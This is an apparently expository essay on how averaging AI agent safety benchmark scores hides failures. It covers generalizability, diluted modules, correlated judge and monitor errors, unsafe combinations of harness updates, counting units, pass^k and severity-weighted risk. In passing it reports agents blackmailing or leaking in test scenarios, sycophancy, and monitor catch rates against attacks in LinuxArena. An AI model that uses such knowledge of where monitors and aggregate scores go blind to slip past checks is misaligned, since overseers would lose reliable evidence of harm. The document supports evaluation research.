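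The numerator is the variance between the models' general levels. The denominator adds three terms to this variance. The first two come from models doing unusually well or badly on particular tests or in particular configurations, and the third is the remaining variation. All three shrink as the average includes more tests and configurations. A *G* of 1 means the choice of tests and configurations makes no difference to the ranking, and a *G* of 0 means the average contains no information about a general level.

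As an example, suppose the models' general levels have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and a model's score on any one test typically differs from its general level by 10 points. If we ignore the configurations, *G* is 9/(9 + 100), or 0.08, with one test. It rises to 0.26 with four tests and 0.52 with twelve, and reaching 0.8 takes 45.

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) estimated *G* from 60,112 scored responses. Six models were given 2,617 questions from four benchmarks, which cover social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with the user's stated opinion) and whether a model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones. Each model answered directly and through three harnesses. In one, called ReAct, the model reasoned step by step and could use a few simple tools. In another, a second copy of the model criticised the first answer. In the third, map-reduce,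 the model split a question into sub-questions, answered them separately and combined the answers.

*G* was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879. The projected value for twelve benchmarks and eight configurations was 0.51. These values are close to those in the invented example, and for a similar reason. The models differed little in their general level (a standard deviation of about 2.6 points) and a good deal more in how they did on particular benchmarks.

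Some benchmarks were also much harder than others. The choice of benchmark accounted for 15.1% of the variation in single responses and the choice of harness for 0.5%, a contrast Gringras emphasizes. But a hard benchmark lowers all models' scores together without changing their order. The ranking depends more on how the models differ overall, which accounted for 1.5% of the variation, and on their differing strengths on particular benchmarks, which accounted for 1.9%.

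The interval is so wide because *G* is calculated from only five models. Gringras had no valid sycophancy results for the sixth, Gemini 3 Pro. The estimate also changes with the analysis. It is 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, 0.37 with a method that can include all six models, and 0.00 on the data before he excluded faulty records. An earlier account of the study, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, gave 0.000 and called separate reporting "a mathematical necessity". The October 2026 revision more carefully claims that the data cannot show whether the composite is nearly useless or very good, and that nobody should base a release decision on such a number. The interval justifies this claim, but it does not show that every safety composite is unreliable.

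The study's choice of tests and models limits how far it applies to other agents. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, and none lets a model delete a file or send money. *G* also depends on which models are included, because adding a few that do very badly would increase the variance between models and raise *G* without any change to the tests. Gringras also built his testing software with help from Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models, and asks for an independent team to repeat the work.

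On the sycophancy test, the pooled result hid large, opposite changes in individual models. Map-reduce raised the pooled share of answers that resisted the user's opinion only from 33.8% to 34.2%. On the same questions, Claude Opus 4.6 fell 16.8 points, from 49.0% to 32.2%, and Llama 4 Maverick rose 18.8 points, from 11.0% to 29.8%. Opus dropped from first to third among the five models.

The answer format can also change how models rank. In a separate experiment, Gringras gave five models the same 70 sycophancy questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. GPT-5.2 did best on the multiple-choice version, with 57.1% to Opus's 42.1%, while Opus did best on the open-ended version, with 75.0% to GPT-5.2's 60.0%. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, because a program extracted the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones. A team that wants a single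 number would therefore also have to choose a way of scoring.

### Safety or general ability?

Tests can also agree because more capable models do better on all of them. In that case, *W* and *G* would be high, but the composite would mostly measure capability. *Safetywashing* (2024), by Ren, Basart and colleagues, made this concern prominent. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, it showed that apparent progress in safety can be entangled with general capability. The paper appeared before most of today's agent tests, so each suite needs its own check for this problem.

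Wang and colleagues measured general knowledge with two exams, MMLU, which covers many school and university subjects, and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. How closely R-Judge results tracked general knowledge depended on the metric. F1 correlated with MMLU at +0.76 and with GPQA at +0.62, while specificity correlated at only +0.16 and +0.07. All four figures come from the same labels on the same records. F1 is higher when a model spots more of the unsafe behaviour, which more knowledgeable models did better, while specificity is calculated only from the harmless records.

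They then compared the combined exam score with three other measures. More knowledgeable models completed more customer-service tasks in a simulated shop (a correlation of +0.60). These models did worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44), and their knowledge was almost unrelated to their resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards (+0.08). On a larger panel of about 40 models, the correlation was −0.16 for avoiding blackmail and leaks and +0.34 for jailbreak resistance, though chance could explain both changes. General ability therefore doesn't affect all safety results in the same direction, and a team can't remove its effect from a composite by subtracting the same amount from every test.

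A partial correlation is a better check. The researcher ranks the models on two safety tests and on the exams, removes from each safety ranking the part that the exam ranking predicts, and correlates what is left. AgentHarm safety and jailbreak resistance still correlated at +0.72 across 19 models, by far the strongest such relationship in the study. Both tests measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests, and the result is consistent with their sharing an underlying property, which would give a team a reason to average them.

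The evidence isn't conclusive. The 95% interval runs from 0.17 to 0.97, but it would include zero if two models without AgentHarm results had done very well on that test. Both tests also use OpenAI language models as graders, which may make the same errors. Knowledge exams don't measure skill with tools, and AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so some of its scores may reflect a lack of skill.

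### When disagreement does no harm

A brake test and a crash test can rank cars differently and both be valid. Wang and colleagues make the same point about their benchmarks. AgentHarm tests what an agent does for a malicious user, and InjecAgent tests what it does when a stranger interferes with an honest user's task. An agent can do well on one and badly on the other, and both results can be correct. Such disagreement is a reason not to use either benchmark as a stand-in for the other, or for safety as a whole.

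It also doesn't rule out a composite. A company may decide as a matter of policy to base half of its score on resistance to injection and half on refusal of harmful tasks. The two halves don't have to measure the same thing, just as the parts of the Human Development Index don't. Wang and colleagues tested whether one score can replace another and explicitly left combinations of scores aside, so their results aren't evidence against such a composite.

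The low *G* is also a weaker objection to a composite when a company's policy names the benchmarks in it. Gringras treated his four benchmarks as a sample from a larger collection because he wanted to know whether a model would keep its rank on other benchmarks. For that purpose, a model's special strength on one benchmark is an error that averaging should remove. If the policy names exactly those four benchmarks, the same strength is part of what the company wants to measure, and the composite can be quite repeatable.

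Such a score describes only performance on the named tests with the chosen weights, and gives no grounds for expecting similar behaviour on a danger that the suite doesn't cover.

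## How an average hides a failing module

Even when a suite tests for a danger, its overall score may barely change when an agent starts failing those tests. The size of the change is simple to calculate, so a team can work out in advance which failures its score would hide.

### The dilution identity

The pooled average can also be written as the sum of the modules' own rates, each multiplied by the module's share of the cases. With *n*ₖ cases and a rate of *r*ₖ in test module *k*, and *N* cases in all, it is

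$$P = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\, r_k$$

If a new version does better or worse in module *k* and exactly as before everywhere else, the other terms cancel when one subtracts the old score from the new one. What remains is

$$\Delta P = \frac{n_k}{N}\,\Delta r_k$$

When a module's score changes, the total score changes by that amount times the module's share of the cases. If a module has a twentieth of the cases and its score falls, the total falls by a twentieth as much. If the total is instead a plain average of *K* module scores, each module's share is 1/*K*. When several modules change at once, their contributions add up.

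The identity also limits how much one module can change the pooled score. Even if module *k* goes from a perfect result to complete failure, the score falls by only *n*ₖ/*N*. A team that investigates only when the score drops by at least 5 points will never react to a failure confined to a module with 4% of the cases.

*Layer-Isolated Evaluation* tests a food-ordering agent with 238 cases in 23 slices, and nearly every slice is a test module for a single layer of the agent. When the developers made the defence scan let everything through, 12 of the 19 cases in its slice failed, and the slice's score fell by 63.16 points. The identity gives a fall of 19/238 × 63.16 = 5.04 points in the total score, which matches the published figure. Since the identity is algebra, the match only confirms that no other slice changed.

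The same arithmetic is more worrying for the slice that tests the allergen blocklist. It has six cases, so if all six failed and nothing else changed, the total would fall from 100% to 97.5%. Of the 19 slices that contain any cases, 11 are small enough to fail completely while the total stays above 95%. Giving the 19 slices equal weight would make only some failures more visible. Losing the allergen slice would lower the total by 5.3 points instead of 2.5, but the defence fault would lower it by 3.3 points instead of 5.0.

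### One fault at a time

The developers broke the agent on purpose to find out whether the separate slices would reveal a fault that the total hid. They replaced seven layers, one at a time, with degraded versions and reran the whole suite after each change, leaving the code for safety validation and pricing alone. No language model takes part, so a case gives the same result every time. They started each pass with a fresh copy of the agent because, in an earlier attempt, orders left over from one pass had made unrelated slices fail in the next.

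The counts of failed cases below follow from the published percentages.

| Fault | Cases in the layer's slice | Change in slice | Change in total | Failed cases in slice | Failed cases elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent never escalates | 16 | −50.0 pp | −4.6 pp | 8 | 3 |
| Intent signals missing | 20 | −25.0 pp | −4.2 pp | 5 | 5 |
| Defence scan allows everything | 19 | −63.2 pp | −5.0 pp | 12 | 0 |
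| Out-of-domain requests never rejected | 11 | −36.4 pp | −1.7 pp | 4 | 0 |
| Requests not reformulated | 15 | −80.0 pp | −5.9 pp | 12 | 2 |
| Requests not split into sub-goals | 11 | −90.9 pp | −5.9 pp | 10 | 4 |
| Ontology finds nothing | 21 | −95.2 pp | −26.5 pp | 20 | 43 |

Six of the faults were local, lowering the total by 1.7 to 5.9 points and the slice for the broken layer by 25 to 91 points. The fault in the ontology layer spread much further, because this layer matches a customer's words to the agent's standard identifiers and many later layers depend on it. When it found no matches, nine slices got worse, and the agent began failing all six cases in the allergen slice even though the safety code was unchanged.

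For five of the seven faults, the broken layer's slice fell further than any other, and for the other two it had the second-largest drop. An engineer who sees one slice fall sharply knows which layer to check first, while a broad decline points to a layer that others depend on.

The developers' own suite starts at 100% and always gives the same results, so anyone watching would notice even a fall of 1.7 points, though not its cause. Their argument that falls of a few points would go unnoticed in a dashboard's noise is better suited to live tests. If an agent is safe in 90% of 238 independent cases, the difference between the scores of two separately tested versions has a standard error of about 2.8 points, and four of the six local falls are less than twice that.

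The developers then repeated the experiment with a second menu, from Starbucks in Singapore, and 16 new cases. Each fault lowered the score for its matching slice by 50 to 100 points, and six of the seven left the other slices unchanged. The total score fell by 6 to 38 points, far more than before, because each slice made up a larger share of this small suite.

These results are less impressive than the size of the falls suggests. The developers chose the faults themselves and had written each slice to detect failures in its own layer, so a large fall in the matching slice was almost certain. They point out that they had not built in the small movement in most other slices. They also brought back two real bugs from the agent's history, but neither changed the result of any case, because the suite did not cover the affected behaviour. The suite also compares the agent only with its own past,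 so a result that was wrong when the developers locked it will keep counting as a pass.

### A module without cases

Four of the 23 slices, including those for tool routing and memory, contain no cases. The suite reports "no result" for them. If a slice loses its last case, the suite counts it as a failure, so nobody can improve the score by deleting tests.

Leaving an untested module out of the mean gives the same module average as assuming that the module would score exactly the average of the others. Suppose the team behind the invented suite had never written its ten cases on irreversible actions. Version 2 was safe in 98.3% of the cases on harmful requests and 90% of those on prompt injection.

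| Treatment of irreversible actions | Module average of version 2 |
|---|---|
| Tested (40% safe) | 76.1% |
| Left out | 94.2% |
| Counted as a pass | 96.1% |
| Counted as a failure | 62.8% |

Not testing its worst module raises the team's average by 18 points. With that result missing, the team knows only that the true average is between 62.8% and 96.1%, a range too wide to be very useful. It is better to report the results for the two tested modules and write "no result" beside the third. Counting the missing result as a failure in the average would mix the measurement with a separate decision about whether a missing result should block a release.

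After a batch of fixes, the food-ordering agent failed to place the order in about half of the exchanges where a customer had explicitly confirmed it. The automatic judge of live conversations barely detected the change, and the developers found it only through exhaustive human review. The test that would have caught the fault belongs in the empty routing slice. Reporting "no result" for that slice would have shown the team that it was untested, though it would not have caught the fault.

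Missing results also distort comparisons between systems. *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation* (2023) describes them as increasingly common, partly because large models are expensive to run on every task. If each system's mean covers only the tests it completed, a system that skipped the hardest test gains an advantage.

Very small modules need a similar warning because a perfect result on a few cases can easily be luck. The developers of the food-ordering agent flag two slices for this reason, one with a single case and one with three.

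### Checks that miss the same errors

Even a complete table of module results doesn't show how safe the whole system is. Suppose an agent's actions go through three safety checks, each of which misses 10% of dangerous actions, and an action does harm only if all three miss it. If the misses are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of dangerous actions do harm. If the three checks miss the same actions, 10% do. If the checks always catch each other's misses, none do. In all three cases, testing each check separately gives a 90% detection rate.

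When language models serve as judges, their errors are far from independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. Each model was wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs. If their errors were independent, all nine would be expected to be wrong on 0.04 pairs, but all nine were wrong on 51.

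For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *φ*, a standard formula gives the number of independent judges that they are worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\varphi}$$

Kohli measured a correlation (*φ*) of 0.39 between the models' errors, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Some sentence pairs are hard, but differences in difficulty, judged by how much people disagreed, explained only a small part of the shortfall in the panel's accuracy. If two safety checks each missed 10% of dangerous actions and their errors were equally correlated, about 4.5% of dangerous actions would get past both, compared with 1% if the errors were independent. This is only an illustration, because judging sentences is a different task from judging an agent's actions.

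Choosing more varied models may not be enough. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judge models were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and that varying the model family or prompt style did not remove their shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more when the models are individually accurate or come from the same developer. In work closer to agent safety, *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites an earlier test of a jailbreak defence in which every measurable pair of layers tended to miss the same attacks.

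*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) concludes that a safety technique that fails more often can be more useful than one that fails less often, if it fails in different situations. If one check misses 10% of cases, adding a second that misses the same 10% doesn't help, but adding an independent one that misses 30% reduces the joint misses to 3%. A team that chose the second check by its module score would pick the one that doesn't help.

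### Safe parts, unsafe combinations

Parts that are safe on their own can also be dangerous together. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*. An update to an agent's prompt adds Bob to a group that is allowed to use the bank accounts on a list, and an update to the agent's memory adds an account to that list. Neither update alone gives Bob access to the new account, but together they do.

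Zhang and colleagues looked for such failures in an agent whose memory, prompts, skills and tools changed with experience, with no attacker involved. For each user request, they tested the agent with its original harness, with each of two updates alone, and with both together. They kept only the combinations in which the first three set-ups were safe and the agent could still do its job with either update alone. Both updates together caused a safety violation in 22 of 157 combinations on AgentDojo's banking cases, 2 of 11 on Agent-SafetyBench and 19 of 1,243 on Agent Security Bench. They also checked the tool calls and their effects for evidence that the violation depended on both updates, which helps to rule out chance failures.

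Testing every pair of updates would not have been enough either, because in 18 further combinations the agent was safe with any two of three updates and unsafe with all three. The study used one model, Qwen3-32B, and the rates depend heavily on how the researchers built the combinations, so they are not estimates of how often updates conflict in practice. But the results do show that approving each update separately can lead to an unsafe agent. A model and a harness can also interact. Map-reduce made one of the models Gringras tested more sycophantic and another less sycophantic.

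*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) formally proves that separate approvals can't guarantee a safe whole unless somebody also rules out dangerous combinations of capabilities. If a forbidden outcome requires two capabilities at once, and each of two agents has a different one, the agents can reach that outcome together even though neither can alone.

### Errors that travel from step to step

Agents usually work in several steps, and a mistake in one step spoils the input of the next. In *AgentEval*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) traced such errors in three agents, for customer service, data analysis and document processing. They recorded which steps fed which others and had a language model score each step from 1 to 5. When a step scored below its pass mark, they counted the failure as carried over if a step that fed it had also failed, and as a root cause if not.

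The 450 test cases contained 847 failing steps. Of these, 312 were root causes and the other 535 (63.2%) resulted from earlier failures. An average over all steps would therefore count each original fault about 2.7 times. In the customer-service agent, one bug cut off text while the agent retrieved company policies. This bug caused 23% of the failures, and fixing it lowered the failure rate by 8 percentage points.

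An average over final outputs has the opposite weakness. In 150 of the cases, people identified 195 failing steps. A judge that saw only the final output flagged 41% of them, a judge that marked each step but ignored the links between steps flagged 67%, and the full method flagged 89%. Much of the gap between the first two judges was inevitable, because a judge that sees only the final output can detect an earlier failure only if it leaves a visible trace there. Some of the missed steps may have done no harm, since a later step can repair an earlier mistake. But a step can also do irreversible harm even when the final answer looks perfect.

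Guo and colleagues studied the quality of the agents' work rather than their safety, at a single organisation and with models that are now old (Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B). Their rule for finding root causes is also rough. It identified the right step in 72% of cases, compared with 81% agreement between human experts. The share of failures that spread from one step to another will differ elsewhere, but any agent whose steps depend on each other will have some.

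### What each kind of test can find

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) compared module tests with whole-system tests in *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems*. They measured task success in simulated robots, not safety in language-model agents. A separately trained module controlled each of four phases: reaching, grasping, lifting and placing. The researchers replaced one module at a time with another version and checked whether the whole robot still did as well.

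On a peg-in-hole task, replacing the reaching module seemed to make no difference on average because the gains and losses cancelled out. Individual replacements raised the success rate by as much as 55 points or lowered it by as much as 59.

Of the 48 replacements across all four phases, 24 brought no improvement, and Qin and colleagues counted these as regressions. Testing each new module alone caught 13 of them (54.2%), and retesting the whole robot with a tolerance of 5 points caught 12 (50%). The difference is one regression, and the whole-robot test missed only ties and falls within its tolerance, so the result doesn't show that module tests are better.

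A combination of the two did best. It relied on the module test when the old and new modules differed by at least 10 points and retested the whole robot otherwise. It caught 62.5% of the regressions with half as many whole-robot tests, but there were so few regressions that its lead could be due to chance.

A second task, opening a door, shows why a module that does well on its own may not help the whole robot. One robot failed every time because of its grasping module. With a better grasping module, it succeeded in 83.3% of 30 attempts. But the robot still failed every time when it was given a new placing module that had succeeded 80% of the time on its own, because the earlier phases had gone wrong before that module took over.

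A module test is the right way to check whether a part still does its job, and it is often quick enough to repeat after every change. The food-ordering agent's checks take about 2.4 seconds in all, while a single live conversation typically takes 73. A team has to test the whole agent to learn whether it does harm, because shared misses, clashing updates and errors that travel between steps show up only then. Those tests can't cover everything either. With ten stored states each for memory, prompts and tools, Zhang and colleagues' formula gives 1,300 combinations. A team therefore needs both kinds of test, and averaging them into one figure would let good module results offset a bad result for the whole agent.

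## How an average over cases hides rare and severe failures

The score for a single test module is already an average. To calculate it, testers must decide what counts as one result, how to combine repeated runs, and whether deleting a customer database should weigh more than misfiling a document. Two agents with the same score can therefore differ greatly in how often they do serious harm.

### Steps, interactions and tasks

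Suppose an agent carries out 100 tasks of 20 steps each, and 20 of the 2,000 steps are unsafe. The agent is safe on 99% of its steps. It is also safe on 99% of its tasks if all 20 unsafe steps fall in one task, but on only 80% if they fall in 20 different tasks.

The unit of counting also affects the scores of guards, models that check an agent's next tool call and block it if it looks unsafe. *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) recalculated the results of a guard called TS-Guard on 731 recorded steps from 197 interactions. The 72 harmful interactions average 7.3 steps each, and the 125 harmless ones average fewer than two. Harmful interactions therefore make up only 37% of the interactions but contain 72% of the steps.

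| What counts equally | Accuracy | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each step | 0.848 | 0.902 | 0.754 |
| Each interaction | 0.724 | 0.719 | 0.776 |

The guard's decisions are the same in both rows. The published figures imply that it flagged about 97% of the unsafe steps under either weighting, and wrongly flagged 46% of the harmless steps, or 42% if each interaction counts equally. F1 falls because the harmless interactions, where the false alarms occur, carry 63% of the weight instead of 28%. Balanced accuracy barely changes because it doesn't depend on the mix of harmless and unsafe results.

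As on R-Judge, always answering "unsafe" gets a high F1 here, 0.836 on the steps, compared with 0.902 for the guard. If each interaction had equal weight, that fixed answer would score about 0.54. The guard's F1 would also fall, but its lead would grow from 0.07 to 0.18.

False alarm rates also depend on whether they are measured per session or per action. Demirkiran and Ernstberger also looked at LinuxArena, a test environment in which agents work on live software systems and Claude Opus 4.6 rates how suspicious each action is. With an alarm threshold that flags 1% of harmless sessions, this monitor caught 43% of 70 attacks. With a threshold that flags 1% of harmless actions, it caught an estimated 79% of a slightly larger set of 74. The higher catch rate comes with many more false alarms. A harmless session contains about 62 actions, so the monitor would raise more than one false alarm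 for every two harmless sessions.

Demirkiran and Ernstberger recommend reporting results at least for the unit used in the deployment claim. For example, a company that promises to handle customers' requests safely should report results per request. An engineer repairing the guard will still want results for each step.

### The same mean from different runs

Two agents each run 100 cases ten times each, and both are safe on 95% of runs. Agent A has a 5% chance of failing each run, whatever the case, while agent B always fails the same five cases and no others. On average, agent A is safe on all ten runs in about 60% of cases (0.95¹⁰), and agent B in 95%.

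The measure that separates them is called pass^k (read "pass hat k"), and it comes from τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark of customer-service tasks. It is the chance that *k* runs of the same case all succeed, averaged over the cases. If case *i* ends safely with probability *p*ᵢ and there are *N* cases, then

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i^{\,k}$$

Testers don't know *p*ᵢ, so they have to estimate it from the runs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the usual estimate for a case with *c* successes in *n* runs, which is the share of all possible sets of *k* runs that contain no failure:

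$$\widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

A case that was safe on nine runs out of ten gets 0.9 in an ordinary average but only 0.5 for *k* = 5, because half of the possible sets of five runs include the failure. The formula assumes that the order of the runs doesn't matter, so each run has to start from the same state. If one run deletes a file and the next starts without it, the estimate is invalid.

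A similar-looking measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds. It suits a programmer who can try several solutions and keep the best, but it is a poor measure of safety because an agent that leaks a password on four runs out of five would still get full credit. The two measures can differ widely. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested agents on 507 business tasks with 20 runs each, measuring success rather than safety. Kimi-K3 solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once, but only 17.6% on all 20 runs (its pass^20). GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth by average success, at 58.3%, but second by pass^20, at 46.9%.

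Testers who run each case only once cannot tell agents A and B apart, because both will fail about five cases in a hundred. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), published results too often come from a single run.

Agent B's higher pass^k doesn't show which agent is safer. If each of the 100 situations comes up once in real use, both agents fail about five times. If one of the five cases agent B fails involves deleting a company's only backup, it deletes the backup every time that case comes up. But *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that engineers can investigate a fixed set of failures, like agent B's, and put guardrails around those tasks, which is much harder when the failures change from run to run.

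Pass^k also does not show whether the remaining cases fail sometimes or always. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for medical reasoning, therefore also reports how often all runs of a case give the same verdict, right or wrong. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those that an agent solves on every run, on some runs and on none. Sorting safety cases the same way would give expected counts of about 60, 40 and 0 for agent A and exactly 95, 0 and 5 for agent B. An engineer learns more from these three counts than from the mean or pass^k, and they take up hardly any more room.

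### A floor for each scenario

A team can also use pass^k as a condition for release. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) describes a method for companies in which the team first writes a contract stating what an agent must and must not do. The team turns each rule into scenarios and each scenario into many test cases, then runs each case three to five times. A scenario's pass^k rate is the share of its cases in which every run passes. Song requires 100% for rules about safety, authority and declining to answer when evidence is missing, because one forbidden action in five runs would still be a breach in production. Rules about quality have a lower threshold, such as 95%.

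An invented example in the paper shows how the floor works. An agent that approves product reviews gets a new prompt meant to make it send fewer angry but acceptable reviews to human staff. The table shows how many cases pass on all five runs.

| Scenario group | Cases | Old version | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reviews | 120 | 114 | 119 |
| Unclear or outdated policy | 40 | 38 | 38 |
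| Reviews that need no human check | 20 | 10 | 17 |
| Reviews containing personal data | 20 | 20 | 17 |
| Total | 200 | 182 (91.0%) | 191 (95.5%) |

(The paper reports 93.5% for the new prompt, but its own counts add up to 191.) The total improves, but the agent now publishes three reviews containing personal data, so the floor blocks the release. The separate requirement for personal data revealed the problem, which even pass^5 did not show when averaged over all the cases.

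Song presents these numbers as an illustration, so they aren't evidence of how often such a floor would catch real faults. The floor is stricter when the team runs more tests. Suppose an agent has an independent 1% chance of breaking a safety rule on each run. With 20 cases and five runs of each, it has a 37% chance of passing without a breach. With five cases and three runs of each, the chance is 86%. A team could therefore make the 100% requirement easier to meet by writing fewer cases, so the requirement should also set a minimum number of cases and runs. Passing still wouldn't prove that breaches never happen, since zero observed failures only put an upper bound on the failure rate.

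A strict floor also needs an accurate check. If an automatic judge wrongly reports a breach on 1% of safe runs, a perfect agent has a 63% chance of failing at least one of 100 runs. Song's method therefore uses fixed program code to check the safety rules wherever it can. For example, code can test whether a published review contains an email address. If the check can't reach a verdict, the run counts as a failure.

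### Risk as a list and as a curve

Two failures can be equally frequent and differ greatly in the damage they do. Engineers who study nuclear power plants and other dangerous systems have dealt with this for decades, and many of them start from a definition by Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. A risk analysis, they wrote, answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each possible event gets a line with a description *s*ᵢ, a probability *p*ᵢ and a measure of damage *x*ᵢ, and the risk is the whole list:

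$$R = \{(s_i, p_i, x_i)\}, \quad i = 1, 2, \dots, N$$

An analyst can make a risk curve by sorting the list by damage and adding up the probabilities from the worst event down. The curve gives the probability of suffering at least a given amount of damage.

Kaplan and Garrick objected to the common definition of risk as probability times consequence. Adding up those products gives the expected damage, which is the mean of the risk curve. They argued that a single number is not enough to communicate risk, and that even one curve is not enough because it leaves out the analyst's uncertainty about the curve. A current textbook, TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, likewise starts from the set of scenarios and treats expected value as one of several measures calculated from it.

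An average can hide rare, severe failures, as two hypothetical office agents show. Each handles 10,000 tasks a year. Agent C often sends a document to the wrong colleague, and each mistake costs €10 to fix. Agent D very rarely deletes records, but rebuilding them would cost €100,000.

| | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm per task | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Cost of each harm | €10 | €100,000 |
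| Expected cost per task | €1 | €1 |
| Chance of losing at least €1,000 in a year | almost 100% | 9.5% |
| Chance of losing at least €50,000 in a year | almost 0% | 9.5% |

A test of 1,000 typical tasks would show agent C to be safe about 90% of the time, and would have a 99% chance of making agent D look perfectly safe. The two agents have the same expected cost. Only the last two rows, which are points on the risk curve, show that agent C costs a steady €10,000 or so a year, while agent D carries a one-in-ten chance of a loss that might close a small company. A large company that runs thousands of independent agents could reasonably ignore this difference, because its losses would average out. The mean is also a poor guide when money can't undo the harm.

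Damage can also come in several kinds, such as lost money and leaked health records. Kaplan and Garrick would measure each kind separately, which turns the curve into a surface. Their example is a table for spent nuclear fuel carried by train, in which each entry is the probability that at least a certain number of people receive at least a certain dose of radiation. An agent's testers could make a similar table with the number of customers affected on one axis and the sensitivity of the leaked data on the other.

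Kaplan and Garrick's definition also covers events that nobody has thought of. A critic of a well-known reactor study had argued that no list of accidents can be complete. They accepted this and proposed adding an entry to the list for all other scenarios, with a probability based on the available evidence, including the fact that none of these events has happened. An average over test cases has no such entry, so it leaves out situations that nobody wrote a case for.

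### Weights for severity

Rabanser and colleagues put severity into a score for agents. They ran 15 models on two benchmarks of ordinary tasks, without attackers, and used a language model to judge whether each agent broke rules such as verifying a customer's identity or charging the right amount. A task with violations gets the weight of its worst one: 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. The safety score is

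$$\text{safety} = 1 - P(\text{violation}) \times E(\text{severity} \mid \text{violation})$$

where the last factor is the average severity of the tasks with violations. Rabanser and colleagues also report that factor separately, as one minus the average severity, but it is easy to misread. Suppose an agent commits three low-severity violations and one of high severity. If its developers fix the three minor ones, the average severity of what remains rises from 0.44 to 1, and the harm severity score drops from 0.56 to 0, although the agent is safer than before. The product avoids this because it also takes account of the falling number of violations.

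The paper credits this formula to Kaplan and Garrick, but they called that way of defining risk misleading, and their objection applies here. Multiplying the violation rate by the average severity of the violations gives the average severity over all tasks, so an agent scores 0.99 whether 1% of its tasks end in a high-severity violation or 4% end in a low-severity one.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability. They call safety violations a "tail phenomenon", meaning that what matters is the rare extreme. Their example is an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1%. They want to treat safety as a hard constraint instead. Including it in the average would largely hide such harm. If safety were one of four equally weighted parts, the agent in their example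 would score only a quarter of a percentage point lower than an otherwise identical agent that was perfectly safe.

Leaving safety out doesn't make the overall score more informative about the catastrophe, though, because the score then doesn't fall at all. The approach works only if somebody also checks the safety results and rejects an agent that does badly on them. Because the safety score is itself an average, an agent with a few catastrophes and no minor violations could still pass a limit on that score, so the limit has to apply to the severe violations themselves. Rabanser and colleagues admit that the overall score is incomplete, and they plan to look for a principled way to include safety.

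The weights are also open to dispute. A factor of four between low-severity and high-severity violations seems small if the low-severity one is a skipped formality and the high-severity one exposes thousands of customers' data. But the plain share of safe tasks counts both violations equally, which is much harder to defend.

The exact weights often don't matter to the ranking. Suppose that out of every 100 tasks, agent E commits six low-severity violations and agent F two high-severity ones. By the plain share of safe tasks, agent F is better, at 98% to 94%. With the weights from the paper, agent E is better, at 98.5% to 98%. Agent E comes out ahead whenever a high-severity violation counts more than three times as much as a low-severity one, so people who disagree about whether the right factor is 10 or 1,000 can still agree on agent E. A report that gives this break-even factor lets readers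 apply their own judgement. If the factor lies in the range that people actually dispute, the data don't settle the ranking, and the report should make that clear.

Aviation avoids part of the problem by setting a separate limit for each level of severity. Rabanser and colleagues' survey of safety-critical industries describes how certification classifies failures as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic and sets stricter limits for more severe failures, with catastrophic ones limited to less than one per billion flight hours. Fewer minor failures cannot make up for a crash, so there is no need to decide how many minor failures equal one. Someone still has to set the limits and classify failures, but those questions are easier to put to the people responsible.

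Some recent proposals for companies also separate different kinds of failure. Song assigns every run to one of five classes, from a prohibited action to a correct resolution, and allows no prohibited actions. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) keeps its measurements separate, has testers set minimum results before the runs begin, and calls for reporting both the frequency and the severity of errors. It also suggests more runs where mistakes would have greater consequences, which is sensible because severe failures may be too rare to appear in an ordinary test.

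One of the two benchmarks in Rabanser and colleagues' reliability study was reduced to 26 tasks because an earlier check had found errors in the other 24. The study ran each task five times, giving 130 runs in ordinary conditions. If a severe violation happens once in 1,000 runs, there is an 88% chance that none of the 130 will contain one. The study found that high-severity violations were rare and that the newest models had the fewest violations overall, but 130 runs are too few to distinguish a rate of one in 1,000 from one in a million.

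### Searching for rare unsafe paths

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and in normal use the software picks one at random according to these probabilities, so runs of the same case can take different paths. Many safety tests instead use greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, or sample only a few paths. If an agent takes an unsafe path on 0.5% of runs, five sampled runs will miss it 97.5% of the time, but 10,000 real uses would produce about 50 unsafe outcomes.

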